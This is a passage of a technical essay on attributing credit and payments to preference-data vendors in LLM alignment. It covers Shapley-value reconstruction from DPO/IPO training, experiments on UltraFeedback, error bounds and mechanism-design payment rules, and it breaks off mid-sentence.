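Language model arithmetic, which inspired the reconstruction, generates text without more training by combining several models' next-token outputs at each step. In the example, though, the combined model would begin with "Sure" half the time, so its score would not be the score of the model that sequential training produces.

Model merging instead adds together changes to the models' weights. In their first version, Tamine and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each source, which is a small set of extra weights trained while the base model's weights stay frozen. They combined adapters to build each coalition's model, then scored the responses it generated to the test prompts. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to these scores, because a model's log-probabilities aren't a linear function of its weights. The revision drops merging and uses the formula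 to score fixed responses.

How far merging departs from the formula depends on how much the weights move. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the preference gap of a merged model as

$$G\Big(\theta_0+\sum_i\tau_i\Big)\approx G(\theta_0)+\sum_i\langle\tau_i,\nabla G(\theta_0)\rangle,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the base model's weights, $\tau_i$ is the change that training on source $i$ made to them, and $G$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. To this first order, adding weights and adding log-policy ratios come to the same thing. For larger changes the approximation leaves out curvature, including terms in which two sources' changes interact.

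Sasaki and Sato also merged GPT-2 Medium models trained separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. Compared with the single-task models, merging reduced their performance measure for the two tasks by 0.027 and 0.026 with DPO models, and by 0.110 and 0.102 with supervised fine-tuned models. They attribute the difference to DPO changing fewer of the weights that matter for the other task.

This helps anyone who wants one model with both skills, but merging and valuation have somewhat different aims. Someone merging models wants each source not to interfere with the other's task, and some merging methods trim weight changes that conflict. If C does make A's answers less helpful, a Shapley value should count that harm. A developer who trimmed the conflicting changes would be valuing a model that no training rule in the contract produces.

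### When there is no single finite optimum

The derivation requires each source to have one finite score function. DPO often fails this condition because a unanimous preference pushes the optimal gap between the two responses' scores to infinity, the problem that led to IPO. Suppose every labeller in A prefers the first of two responses and every labeller in C prefers the second. Adding their DPO effects means subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined. IPO gives two finite gaps of equal size and opposite sign, which cancel.

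DPO has a finite optimum only if, however the compared responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained toy policies on three responses with one verdict per pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO pushed the first response's probability to 1 at every regularisation strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when regularisation was strong. If the third response had instead beaten the first, each response would have had one win and one loss, and DPO's optimum would have been finite.

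Real preference data rarely comes close to that. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed data in which no response appears in more than one pair, and assumed a model that could set every response's probability separately. Every DPO optimum then has infinite gaps, and $\beta$ affects only how quickly training approaches one. Under Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, if some weight change can satisfy every triple, the direction of the weight change converges while its size keeps growing. A DPO-trained singleton model may therefore capture the direction of a source's effect, while the size depends on when training stopped. If the developer trains longer on A than on C, the reconstructed coalition is weighted towards A.

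IPO prevents infinite gaps but doesn't make up for missing comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which is never compared with the others. The IPO loss then fixes only the odds between the other two. If those odds are 7 to 3, probabilities of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10 give the same loss as 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90. They prove that the optimum is unique when the compared responses cover everything the reference policy could produce.

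*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this looseness "likelihood underdetermination". A loss that depends only on gaps doesn't change if both responses in a triple become equally less likely, and in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both. Fisch and colleagues show that some DPO optima put nearly all the probability on responses that never appeared in the training data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two policies can improve equally on the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

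The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming an unlimited supply of triples from each source, so any response could eventually appear in a comparison. In the experiments, however, Tamine and colleagues keep only one triple per UltraFeedback prompt, made from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With IPO, that fixes one gap per training prompt and doesn't constrain any other response. The valuation then uses the models to rank 16 different responses to prompts that no model trained on, so the ranking depends on how the network generalises and not on the optimum of the loss.

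To remedy this, Guo and colleagues propose applying the penalty for drifting to all possible responses instead of only the labelled ones. At the optimum, if one exists, all unlabelled responses to a prompt then change by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. The full penalty still depends only on differences between log-policy ratios, so the additive argument should carry over if every stage spreads the penalty over responses in the same way. But computing it would require going through every possible response. Their practical method treats the unlabelled ones as a single item, so it no longer determines the probability of each.

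### Prompts that only one source contains

The exact theorem also doesn't cover sources with disjoint prompts. In the UltraFeedback experiments, a typical prompt belongs to only one source. A source's loss is an average over its own prompts, so its score function can take any values on other prompts without changing the loss, which violates the uniqueness assumption. The method therefore relies on generalisation here too.

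The theorem would formally hold if every prompt had at least a tiny probability of appearing in every source, but no dataset of realistic size would bring training close to the optimum on such rare prompts.

It also wouldn't help if each source had no effect on the others' prompts. Only one source could then change the result on each test prompt, so a coalition's score would be the sum of its members' separate scores, and each dataset's Shapley value would equal its score alone. In the running example, the Shapley values would be 6, 6 and 2, and the full set would score 14 points instead of 12, because the overlap between A and B and the boost that C gives to both would disappear. With disjoint prompts, every interaction that makes a Shapley value worth computing comes from generalisation between prompts, which the theorem leaves out.

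The linear approximation gives some reason to expect reconstruction to work anyway. If small weight changes shift every preference gap in proportion, the loss of a stage that starts from its own reference policy depends only on the weight change made during that stage. With the same data, batches and number of steps, training on A would then produce the same weight change whether or not the model had already learned from C. The effects would add up on every prompt, including those not in A, even if training stopped long before the optimum.

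This approach doesn't require a finite optimum or shared prompts, so it fits actual practice better than the exact theorem. It does require the weights to stay close to their initial values, and Sasaki and Sato caution that nothing guarantees this throughout DPO training of large models. The approximation is also likely to get worse as stages accumulate, because each stage moves the weights further from the base model. Developers therefore have the most reason to compare the reconstructed scores of many-source coalitions with those of a model actually trained on the data.

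## Tests on real preference data

Tamine and colleagues made that comparison on UltraFeedback, the public dataset they used for all their valuations. Their experiments changed a great deal between versions of the paper. In the early versions, they scored answers written by combined models. In the latest, they first check whether reconstruction agrees with real training, then score a fixed set of responses.

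### Nine sources with one labeller

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online, supplied 20,000. UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, both largely written by language models, supplied 10,000 each. FLAN, a large set of language-processing tasks, supplied four subsets, including FLAN-CoT, which has 3,000 problems that call for step-by-step reasoning. The remaining prompts came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and FalseQA, which tests whether it accepts a false premise. Counting FLAN's subsets separately gives nine sources.

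For every prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had GPT-4 score their answers. The nine sources therefore differ mainly in their prompts. Because GPT-4 scored the answers for all nine, their effects are probably easier to combine than those of datasets from vendors whose annotators disagree.

The sources also differ in size, and Tamine and colleagues did not rebalance them. After they set aside prompts for testing and choosing checkpoints, ShareGPT had roughly 13,500 triples and FLAN-CoT about 2,000. With batches of 16, one epoch takes about 840 updates on ShareGPT and 130 on FLAN-CoT, so a high value for ShareGPT may reflect its size as much as its quality.

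### Early experiments with generated answers

In the first experiment, Tamine and colleagues valued four of these sources on SmolLM-135M. They trained one LoRA adapter per source with DPO, then combined the adapters to get a model for each of the 15 non-empty coalitions. Each model answered 128 prompts. One reward model scored the answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so each source had two Shapley values, either of which could be negative.

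An intermediate revision extended this to all nine sources. It still used DPO and SmolLM-135M, but combined the models' next-token probabilities instead of their adapters. These sources ranked in the top three on at least one measure:

| Source | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Highest value | Lowest value of all nine |
| UltraChat | Top three | Top three |
| FLAN-NIv2 | Top three | Below the top three |
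| Evol-Instruct | Below the top three | Top three |
| FLAN-CoT | Below the top three | Top three |

All nine harmlessness values were negative, so "top three" in that column means the three closest to zero. Since Shapley values add up to the total gain, the combined model for all nine sources must have scored lower on harmlessness than the base policy. ShareGPT ranked first on helpfulness but lowered harmlessness the most, which a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have missed.

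Tamine and colleagues then tested whether the values were useful for choosing data. They trained real models on the three sources with the highest helpfulness values, on the three with the highest harmlessness values, and on three random sets of three sources.

| Training data | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Top three for helpfulness | −0.382 | 0.316 |
| Top three for harmlessness | −0.393 | 0.363 |
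| Random sets, mean and standard deviation | −0.402 ± 0.015 | 0.346 ± 0.012 |

Each selection did best on the measure it was chosen for, but it beat the random average by at most about 1.4 standard deviations. All three random sets included FLAN-2021, so if that source is weak, the baseline is too low. The clearest difference is that the selection chosen for helpfulness scored 2.5 standard deviations below the random average on harmlessness. The paper concludes that choosing sources this way doesn't substantially degrade the other measure, which seems generous given that figure.

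Picking the sources with the highest Shapley values can produce a bad combination, even when the values are exact. In the running example, A and B have the highest values, but together they gain only 7 points, while either one paired with C gains 10. Training on the top-ranked sources is therefore a rather indirect test of whether the values are right.

The theorem covers neither of these ways of combining models, because it gives scores only for complete responses. There is some evidence, though, that merged models are useful stand-ins for models trained on mixed data. In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of models fine-tuned on separate datasets and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on a mixture of those datasets. Across image-classification tasks and a set of mainly Japanese language tasks, the two models' scores had a strong positive correlation.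 That is enough to pick a promising mixture, as they intended, but they don't claim that the scores match.

*MergeMix* (2026) found a similar pattern on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The scores of merged models rose and fell with those of trained models as the data mixture changed, but at a consistently different level. A constant offset would do limited harm to a valuation. Suppose merging lowers the score of every model with two or more sources by one point. In the running example, the values of A, B and C would each fall by a third of a point, and their order wouldn't change. But an offset that depended on which sources were in the mixture could change the order. Averaging weights is closer to pooled training than to sequential training, where the effects are supposed to add up.

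Generating text also took a surprising amount of compute. For the nine-source experiment, Tamine and colleagues reserved up to 126 GPU-hours to train the nine models and up to 160 to generate and score the coalitions' answers, though actual use may have been lower. Evaluation was allotted more time than training because the method avoided training a separate model for each coalition.

### Comparing reconstruction with repeated training

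The current version of the paper drops generation and directly tests the theory's two predictions, that the order of the sources doesn't matter and that the singleton models determine every coalition's scores. Tamine and colleagues ran the tests with IPO on four base models: SmolLM-135M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the largest at about 3.8 billion parameters.

Neither prediction can hold exactly in practice, because two runs of the same training produce different models if their random seeds differ. The experiment therefore needs a measure of how much difference is normal. As in the comparison of sequential with pooled training, the distance $d(G,G')$ between two models is the average absolute difference between their preference gaps, $G$ and $G'$, on 512 held-out triples.

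The retraining floor, $d_{\text{floor}}(S)$, is the average distance between three runs on the same coalition, in the same order, that differ only in random seed. If the three pairs of runs are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 apart, the floor is 0.9. Two other distances are then compared with it:

$$\rho_{\text{order}}=\frac{d(G_{S,\sigma},\,G_{S,\tau})}{d_{\text{floor}}(S)},\qquad \rho_{\text{recon}}=\frac{d(\hat G_S,\,G_{S,\sigma})}{d_{\text{floor}}(S)}.$$

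The first ratio compares models trained in two different orders, $\sigma$ and $\tau$. The second compares the reconstructed gaps, $\hat G_S$, with those of a model trained on the whole coalition. With a floor of 0.9, a reconstruction 1.35 away from the trained model has a ratio of 1.5.

Tamine and colleagues used coalitions of three, six and all nine sources. The smallest contained Evol-Instruct, ShareGPT and UltraChat, and each larger coalition included the smaller one. They trained on every coalition in alphabetical, reverse alphabetical and mixed order. Four base models, three coalitions and three comparisons of each kind give 36 order ratios and 36 reconstruction ratios, all of which stayed within 2. SmolLM and Qwen showed the same pattern with DPO instead of IPO.

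This is encouraging, particularly for the nine-source coalition, where errors can accumulate over nine stages. But a ratio of 2 is a loose standard. On SmolLM with nine sources, repeated runs were up to 0.90 apart, so a ratio of 2 would allow an average error of 1.8 in the preference gap, enough to change the odds between two responses by a factor of six.

There can also be a consistent error when the ratio is close to 1. The squares of independent differences roughly add, so if random variation contributes 1 unit and a consistent error contributes $b$, the total is about $\sqrt{1+b^2}$. If the reconstruction is as noisy as an ordinary run, a ratio of 1.2 could include a consistent error two thirds as large as the random variation, and a ratio of 2 could include one 1.7 times as large. Consistent errors matter more to vendors than random ones, because an error that favours the same source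 in many coalitions doesn't average out.

The intermediate revision had instead measured order effects relative to how far training moved the model from the base policy. For five pairs of sources, Tamine and colleagues trained with DPO in both orders and divided the difference between the two results by that distance. A ratio of 1 would mean that swapping the order of the sources changed the model as much as training on them did.

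| Measure | SmolLM-135M, average of five pairs | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average of five pairs | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token distributions | 0.013 | 0.510 | 0.622 |
| Token log-probabilities | 0.101 | 0.660 | 0.784 |
| Average preference gap | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.359 |

Order barely mattered on SmolLM. On Qwen, swapping two sources changed the token probabilities about two thirds as much as training did. The last row looks better partly because it averages the preference gaps before comparing them, so opposite changes on different triples cancel out. (The current version avoids this by comparing triple by triple.)

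Qwen's results on the two comparisons are compatible if much of training's effect on individual responses is random, because order effects could then be about as large as seed effects and still be large compared with the total effect of training. The current version also chooses checkpoints differently, so the two sets of runs aren't strictly comparable. But if seeds matter this much, a vendor's credit depends partly on chance in a single training run, however good the reconstruction is.

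### Evidence from outside the team

Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the valuation. The nearest independent evidence comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who ran two-stage DPO experiments with the same kind of sequential training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured all margins against the original base model, so if the effects of two datasets are additive, the final margin on an objective should equal the sum of the margins from training on each alone. For example, training on harmlessness data alone gave a harmlessness margin of 0.925 and training on helpfulness data alone gave −0.362, so the predicted margin after training on both is 0.563.

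| Dataset and objective | Predicted by adding | Observed, objective trained first | Observed, objective trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |

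The predictions are off by 2% to 27%, with a median error of about 11%. Addition also captures the largest interaction, the fall in the HH-RLHF helpfulness margin from 0.73 to between 0.23 and 0.28. These results are good support for the basic idea on a model twice the size of Phi-3.5-mini, with objectives that partly conflict.

The test still measures only averages over two stages, with one seed per configuration. Bhandari and colleagues found that an average margin can hide large changes in opposite directions on individual pairs. This matters for a valuation that picks one response per prompt, because it depends on the individual pairs.

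### Valuing the nine sources without generating text

For the final valuation, Tamine and colleagues used the reconstruction formula with each of the four base models to pick each coalition's answers from the fixed pool of 16 candidates per prompt. A direct calculation would need 511 alignment runs per base model, or 2,044 in total. Reconstruction needs nine singleton runs per base model, or 36 in total, plus 81,920 scorings per base model (ten models, 8,192 candidates each).

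Scoring every candidate with all ten models takes less computation than aligning a single model on ShareGPT. Three epochs on ShareGPT process about $13{,}500\times2\times3=81{,}000$ responses, almost exactly as many as the whole scoring job. But training also has to compute gradients and update the model, and the average UltraFeedback response has 305 tokens, while a candidate has at most 64.

Once the candidates were scored, Tamine and colleagues calculated the Shapley values from all 512 coalitions rather than a sample. They used three reward models, ranging from a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters to UltraRM with 13 billion. The sources' values varied by reward model.

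UltraRM is the least independent of the three because Cui and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores, along with several other preference datasets. A source can therefore receive credit under UltraRM for moving a model toward GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them. UltraRM matched the human preference 71% of the time on average across four sets of human comparisons.

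### Reading a source's value

A value of 0.05 means that, averaged over joining orders, adding the source raises the chosen responses' scores by 0.05 standard deviations on the reward model's scale. The largest possible improvement on this scale is also fairly small. If the 16 rewards for each prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, always choosing the best response would give an average of about 1.77. Nine sources that together raised the choices from average to best would then have values averaging about 0.2. The real maximum is probably lower, because some of the variation in rewards is between prompts, and the choice of response can't affect that part. All three reward models share this scale, but the developer has to decide whether 0.05 under one matters as much as 0.05 under another.

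A negative value means that the source lowered the score on average, as all nine did for harmlessness in the earlier experiment, but the developer shouldn't necessarily remove it. Suppose one of three sources lowers the score by 3 points when added first, but raises it by 1 point when added after at least one other source. Its Shapley value is $(-3+1+1)/3\approx-0.33$, yet removing it from the full set would lower the score by 1 point. To decide whether to remove a source, the developer needs its leave-one-out value, which is available from the same table.

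Values near zero are harder to interpret because they can arise in several ways:

- The source may hardly affect which candidate scores highest. This can happen even if it changes the model's probabilities a lot, provided that it doesn't change the winner.
- It may change many choices between responses that the reward model rates equally.
- Its effects may cancel. A source that adds 0.2 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.2 on the other half has a value of zero, but it isn't harmless to the users who ask the second kind of question.

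The developer can distinguish these cases by counting how often the source changes the chosen response and by looking at its value on each prompt. The spread across prompts also shows which average values are too small to trust. If a source's values on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 512 prompts has a standard error of 0.022, so when the estimate is 0.02, the true value could easily be zero. The standard error doesn't include variation between training seeds.

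ShareGPT's results in the earlier experiment are a good reason to report several values for each source instead of one. ShareGPT had the largest effects of any source, but a weighted average of its helpfulness and harmlessness values could have been close to zero, which would have made it look irrelevant. UltraChat was in the top three on both measures. FLAN-NIv2 was among the best for helpfulness and FLAN-CoT among the best for harmlessness, so a developer who bought FLAN as one dataset would miss this difference. All these results come from the combined next-token models, which the theorem doesn't cover, and from one small base policy.

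### What the tests leave open

The most important missing test is a comparison of reconstructed Shapley values with exact ones. Tamine and colleagues showed that reconstructed preference gaps are fairly close to trained ones for three of the 502 coalitions with at least two sources. But they haven't trained a model on every coalition of even a small set of sources, which is needed to calculate the exact values. For the original four sources, that would require 15 models of 135 million parameters each. The intermediate revision's test of source order already used 60 two-stage runs, so the compute required is hardly prohibitive.

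The tests also used different text from the valuation. They compared UltraFeedback's best and worst answers, which were written by models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker ones. The valuation ranks short responses written by the base policy, which are probably more alike. Reconstruction errors may well be smaller for short responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, but when candidates differ less, smaller errors can also change their ranking. Responses that the base policy rarely writes, such as a kind of refusal it hasn't learned yet, hardly appear in the candidate pool.

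Much larger models are also untested. The DPO results on SmolLM and Qwen suggest that order effects can differ greatly between two small models, so there is little basis for extrapolating to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### From errors in the scores to errors in the values

A developer can work out how accurate the reconstructed utilities have to be. Suppose that the reconstructed utility $\hat v(S)$ is within $e$ of the utility of the trained model for every coalition. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two utilities, so it can be wrong by at most $2e$:

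$$\Big|\big[\hat v(S\cup\{i\})-\hat v(S)\big]-\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]\Big|\le 2e.$$

The Shapley value, like every semivalue, is a weighted average of these contributions, so its error is also at most $2e$.

For nine sources, the bound is slightly better. Reconstruction reproduces the base policy and the singleton models exactly, which removes the error from the first joining position and halves it in the second. The worst case is then

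$$\frac{0+e+7\times2e}{9}=\frac{15e}{9}\approx1.67e.$$

The error in the gap between two sources' values is also at most $2e$, even though each value can be off by that much, because the gap is an average of the differences between $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and $v(S\cup\{j\})$ over coalitions $S$ that contain neither source. Two sources whose reconstructed values are more than $2e$ apart are therefore in the right order.

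In the running example, A's value is half a point higher than C's. Half-point errors in two of the eight scores can erase that lead. If reconstruction produced a score of 6.5 instead of 7 for the pair A, B, and 10.5 instead of 10 for the pair B, C, both A and C would get a value of 3.92.

Errors in the Shapley values should usually be smaller than the worst case. If the errors in the reconstructed scores were independent, with a standard deviation of $s$, each of nine Shapley values would have a standard error of about $0.18s$. But they aren't independent, because a chance error in one singleton model affects every coalition that contains it, so the actual error is likely to lie between this figure and the worst case.

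The retraining-floor experiments measure differences in log-probability, not utility, so they don't supply a value for $e$. Even a large error in log-probability does no harm unless it changes which candidate wins, and a tiny error can do that when two candidates are nearly tied. The developer has to measure $e$ by training models on a few coalitions and scoring them on the actual test.

The full set should be the first choice because its score has a weight of one ninth in every source's value and determines the total to be divided. The nine coalitions that leave out one source should come next, since each has a weight of one ninth in the value of the source it omits. With sequential training in a fixed order, many of these models share their early stages, so all ten take 43 new training stages, compared with 502 for every coalition that the singleton models don't already cover. A few randomly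 chosen coalitions of three to six sources would test the mid-sized coalitions, whose individual weights are small but whose errors could still add up.

Each trained model then scores the same 8,192 candidates as the reconstruction, and the developer compares the two utilities. Retraining one or two coalitions with different seeds shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation. It also helps to check whether the errors go in the same direction whenever a particular source is present, since that is the pattern that shifts credit.

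The largest error in such a sample shows whether the ranking is plausible, though errors for the untrained coalitions could be larger. If two sources are 0.05 apart and the errors are around 0.005, their order is probably correct. If the errors are around 0.04, the developer should treat the two as tied or train more of the coalitions that separate them. The trained scores can replace the reconstructed ones in the table, so none of the extra training is wasted.

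## Turning the values into payments

Once the developer has values it trusts, the simplest way to turn them into money is to divide a budget $M$ in proportion to them:

$$p_i=M\,\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j}.$$

In the running example, splitting a budget of 120,000 dollars in proportion to the Shapley values gives the vendors of A and B about 41,667 dollars each and C's vendor about 36,667. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed the same rule for paying copyright owners whose work a model has learned from. Agreeing on the budget, and on who else has a claim to it, will probably take much longer than calculating the payments.

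### Where the budget comes from

With a fixed budget, the total payment doesn't depend on how much the model improved. If every score in the table were a hundred times smaller, the vendors would still share 120,000 dollars for a gain of 0.12 points. A milder form of this problem appeared when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on the logos of four brands and then asked it for Coca-Cola and DHL logos. The four brands' shares were nearly equal. They consider this good because no brand gets a disproportionate amount, but each brand would collect about a quarter of the royalties for an image that its logos had little to do with.

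The developer could instead pay a fixed price per point. At 10,000 dollars a point, the vendors get the same amounts for a gain of 12 points and a hundredth as much for a gain of 0.12. The payments are then Shapley values converted to dollars, so all four axioms still hold. A fixed budget weakens the case for the Shapley value, because the developer can scale almost any set of values to fill it. Wang and colleagues accept that efficiency loses its meaning once only ratios matter, and suggest that another semivalue might work as well. Scaling leave-one-out values to the same budget would give A and B 26,667 dollars each and C 66,667.

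However, customers don't pay for test points. Suppose they ignore the model unless it gains at least 10 points, in which case it earns the vendors 120,000 dollars. The model reaches that level if it is trained on C and at least one of the other datasets, but not otherwise. With revenue as the utility, C's vendor gets 80,000 dollars and the other two get 20,000 each. In practice nobody knows what a model trained on A and C alone would have earned, so the developer has to use a test score instead, as Wang and colleagues do.

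The maker of the base model may also want a share. *AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing revenue in generative AI markets, counts base-model developers as contributors alongside data providers. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer to the game as an indispensable player and letting it keep its Shapley value. In the running game, the 6.42 points calculated earlier come to 64,167 of the 120,000 dollars. The vendors can divide the rest in their original proportions, as Wang and colleagues propose, or each can take its own value from the four-player game:

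| Rule for the vendors' part (dollars) | Developer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 64,167 | 19,387 | 19,387 | 17,060 |
| Values from the four-player game | 64,167 | 17,500 | 17,500 | 20,833 |

C's vendor goes from the lowest payment to the highest in the four-player game. In that game, a vendor earns credit only if the developer has already joined, which is more likely when the vendor joins late. This favors C, which adds the most when it joins late.

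### Contributors' costs

A vendor can lose money because the Shapley value doesn't account for costs. If every preference triple costs one dollar, A's vendor spends 60,000 dollars and receives 41,667, while B's vendor makes a profit of 11,667 dollars and C's makes 26,667. If A's vendor leaves, B's vendor receives 84,000 dollars of the same budget and C's receives 36,000, and the model gains 10 points instead of 12. The developer loses A even though the budget of 120,000 dollars would have covered all three vendors' costs.

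*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of market, in which a buyer has a fixed budget and each contributor privately knows its costs and decides whether to take part. With Shapley shares, the contributors' decisions may never settle. The paper gives an example in which someone always gains by joining or leaving, no matter who is taking part. This can happen even when extra contributors bring diminishing returns and every cost is a small part of the budget.

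A simpler rule avoids the problem under those conditions. It pays contributor $i$ in the participating group $S$

$$p_i(S)=M\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

The rule pays each participant a share of the budget equal to its leave-one-out value divided by the group's score. If datasets bring diminishing returns, a stable set of participants always exists, and when individual costs are small, its score is at least about half the best achievable within the budget. But preference datasets don't always bring diminishing returns. If only A and C take part, A adds 8 points to C and C adds 4 to A, for a group score of 10, so the rule would pay out $144,000 from a budget of $120,000.

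Another approach lets sellers set their own prices. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which the most a buyer will pay for a dataset depends on what it adds to the data the buyer already has and on the buyer's remaining budget. A developer who owns B and C and values a point at 10,000 dollars would pay at most 20,000 dollars for A. That is a third of A's cost, but A's vendor could still profit by selling the same data to four such developers. Zhang and colleagues also find that a buyer who underpays gains at first but loses later, as sellers leave. Their model assumes these departures, so the finding depends on that assumption.

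A contract could also guarantee each vendor a minimum. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, add such a guarantee to a market that divides revenue by Shapley value. They prove that maximising revenue under the guarantee is computationally hard in general, though the problem is easy with three vendors. The developer reimburses the 100,000 dollars of costs, then divides the other 20,000 by Shapley value, which pays A 66,944 dollars, B 36,944 and C 16,111. Reimbursing costs gives vendors a reason to exaggerate them, a problem Joseph and colleagues leave for later work.

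### Negative values

The contract has to say what happens to a source with a negative value. Suppose that C is the source from the earlier example, which lowers the score by 3 points when it joins first but otherwise adds 1, and that A and B gain 6 points each alone and 11 together. The full set then gains 12 points, and the Shapley values are 6.17 for A, 6.17 for B and −0.33 for C. At 10,000 dollars a point, the options are:

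| Treatment (dollars) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge C's vendor | 61,667 | 61,667 | −3,333 | 120,000 |
| Pay C zero | 61,667 | 61,667 | 0 | 123,333 |
| Pay C zero and rescale the others | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Exclude C and retrain | 55,000 | 55,000 | 0 | 110,000 |

Charging the vendor preserves all four axioms, but few vendors would sign a contract under which they might have to pay for delivering data. Paying zero without rescaling breaks efficiency, since the payments exceed the value of the improvement. Excluding C also breaks efficiency in the original game, because the payments add up to the score of A and B, not of all three. Excluding C hurts everyone in this example, since C's data raises the finished model's score by a point.

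Paying zero to sources with negative values and rescaling the other payments keeps the total right but breaks additivity. For example, a source worth 2 points on helpfulness and −2 on safety earns nothing if the developer calculates one payment for both tests combined. If the developer calculates a payment for each test separately, the source earns 20,000 dollars for helpfulness, before rescaling, and owes nothing for safety.

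Wang and colleagues set negative values to zero separately for each piece of generated content. In one of their experiments, a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value for a medical text, probably because much of the collection is in other languages. With that value set to zero, the collection's owner would lose nothing on medical answers and could still be paid for answers about European politics.

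A floor at zero also means that a source can be paid because of noise in its estimated value. If a worthless source's estimated value has a standard error of half a point, the estimate is positive half the time, and the source earns about 2,000 dollars on average.

Xu and colleagues avoid negative payments by paying a base price per token, plus a premium that depends on quality:

$$P_i=p_{\text{base}}\,T_i\,(1+\beta\hat V_i),$$

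where $T_i$ is the number of tokens, $\hat V_i$ is a score between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ here sets the size of the premium. With $\beta=1$, the best data earns at most twice as much per token as the worst. This is easy to budget for, but a harmful dataset still earns more the longer it is.

### Why a Shapley share doesn't reward honesty

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide credit for the data vendors submitted, but they don't limit what a vendor could have gained by submitting different data.

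In the earlier example, two vendors' labellers each prefer the first of two responses 70% of the time. Under exact sequential training, each vendor's value is 17.2, so each gets 60,000 dollars. Suppose one vendor changes some labels so that its data shows a preference of 90%. The first response's probability then rises from 84.5% to 95.5%, which moves the model further from the labellers' actual preferences. The dishonest vendor's value rises to 32.7 and its payment to 86,400 dollars, while the honest vendor's value falls to 12.7 and its payment to 33,600 dollars.

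People may also misreport because they care how the model behaves. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that expresses its preferences. The provider trains the shared model to maximise the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for drifting from the initial model.

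Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values some responses more than others and gives every response a reward above zero, it can do better by understating its reward for the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. A second theorem covers groups that already give some response zero reward, under conditions that Sun and colleagues argue usually hold.

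Their remedy, an extension of what economists call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each group for the loss that its participation causes the others. Write $W_{-i}(\pi)$ for the other groups' total reward under policy $\pi$, minus the drift penalty. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i=W_{-i}(\pi_{\text{without }i})-W_{-i}(\pi_{\text{with }i}).$$

Suppose group 1 gives the first of two responses a reward of 1 and the second 0.5, while group 2 has the opposite preferences. The groups are the same size, the base policy is evenly split, and the drift penalty is the usual one with strength 1. Group 1 considers reporting a reward of 0 for the second response:

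| Group 1's report | Probability of first response | Group 1's true reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| Exaggerated | 0.62 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

If group 1 exaggerates, it gets a model it prefers, but its payment rises by more than the benefit. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for two groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. Groups benefited from overstating their size or preferences when there were no payments, but honest reporting was best for them once payments were added. To save computation, the researchers picked the final model from a limited set of merged models.

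The exact payments require one extra training run per group, because the provider needs the model it would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing that model from the main run's checkpoints. This takes no extra training, but it no longer strictly guarantees honesty. They also prove that, for training rules that respond smoothly to the reports, any payment rule that makes honesty optimal must equal the exact payment rule plus an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Shapley shares generally don't have this form because they average over all coalitions.

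These payments don't solve the developer's problem with A, B and C. The groups pay the provider because they use the model, but the vendors expect the developer to pay them and may never use it.

A different approach replaces money with influence. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) consider labellers who want their judgements to count as much as possible. Each labeller reports a probability $q$ that the first response is better, and the system later learns the right answer, $a=1$ or $a=0$. It then updates the labeller's weight $w$:

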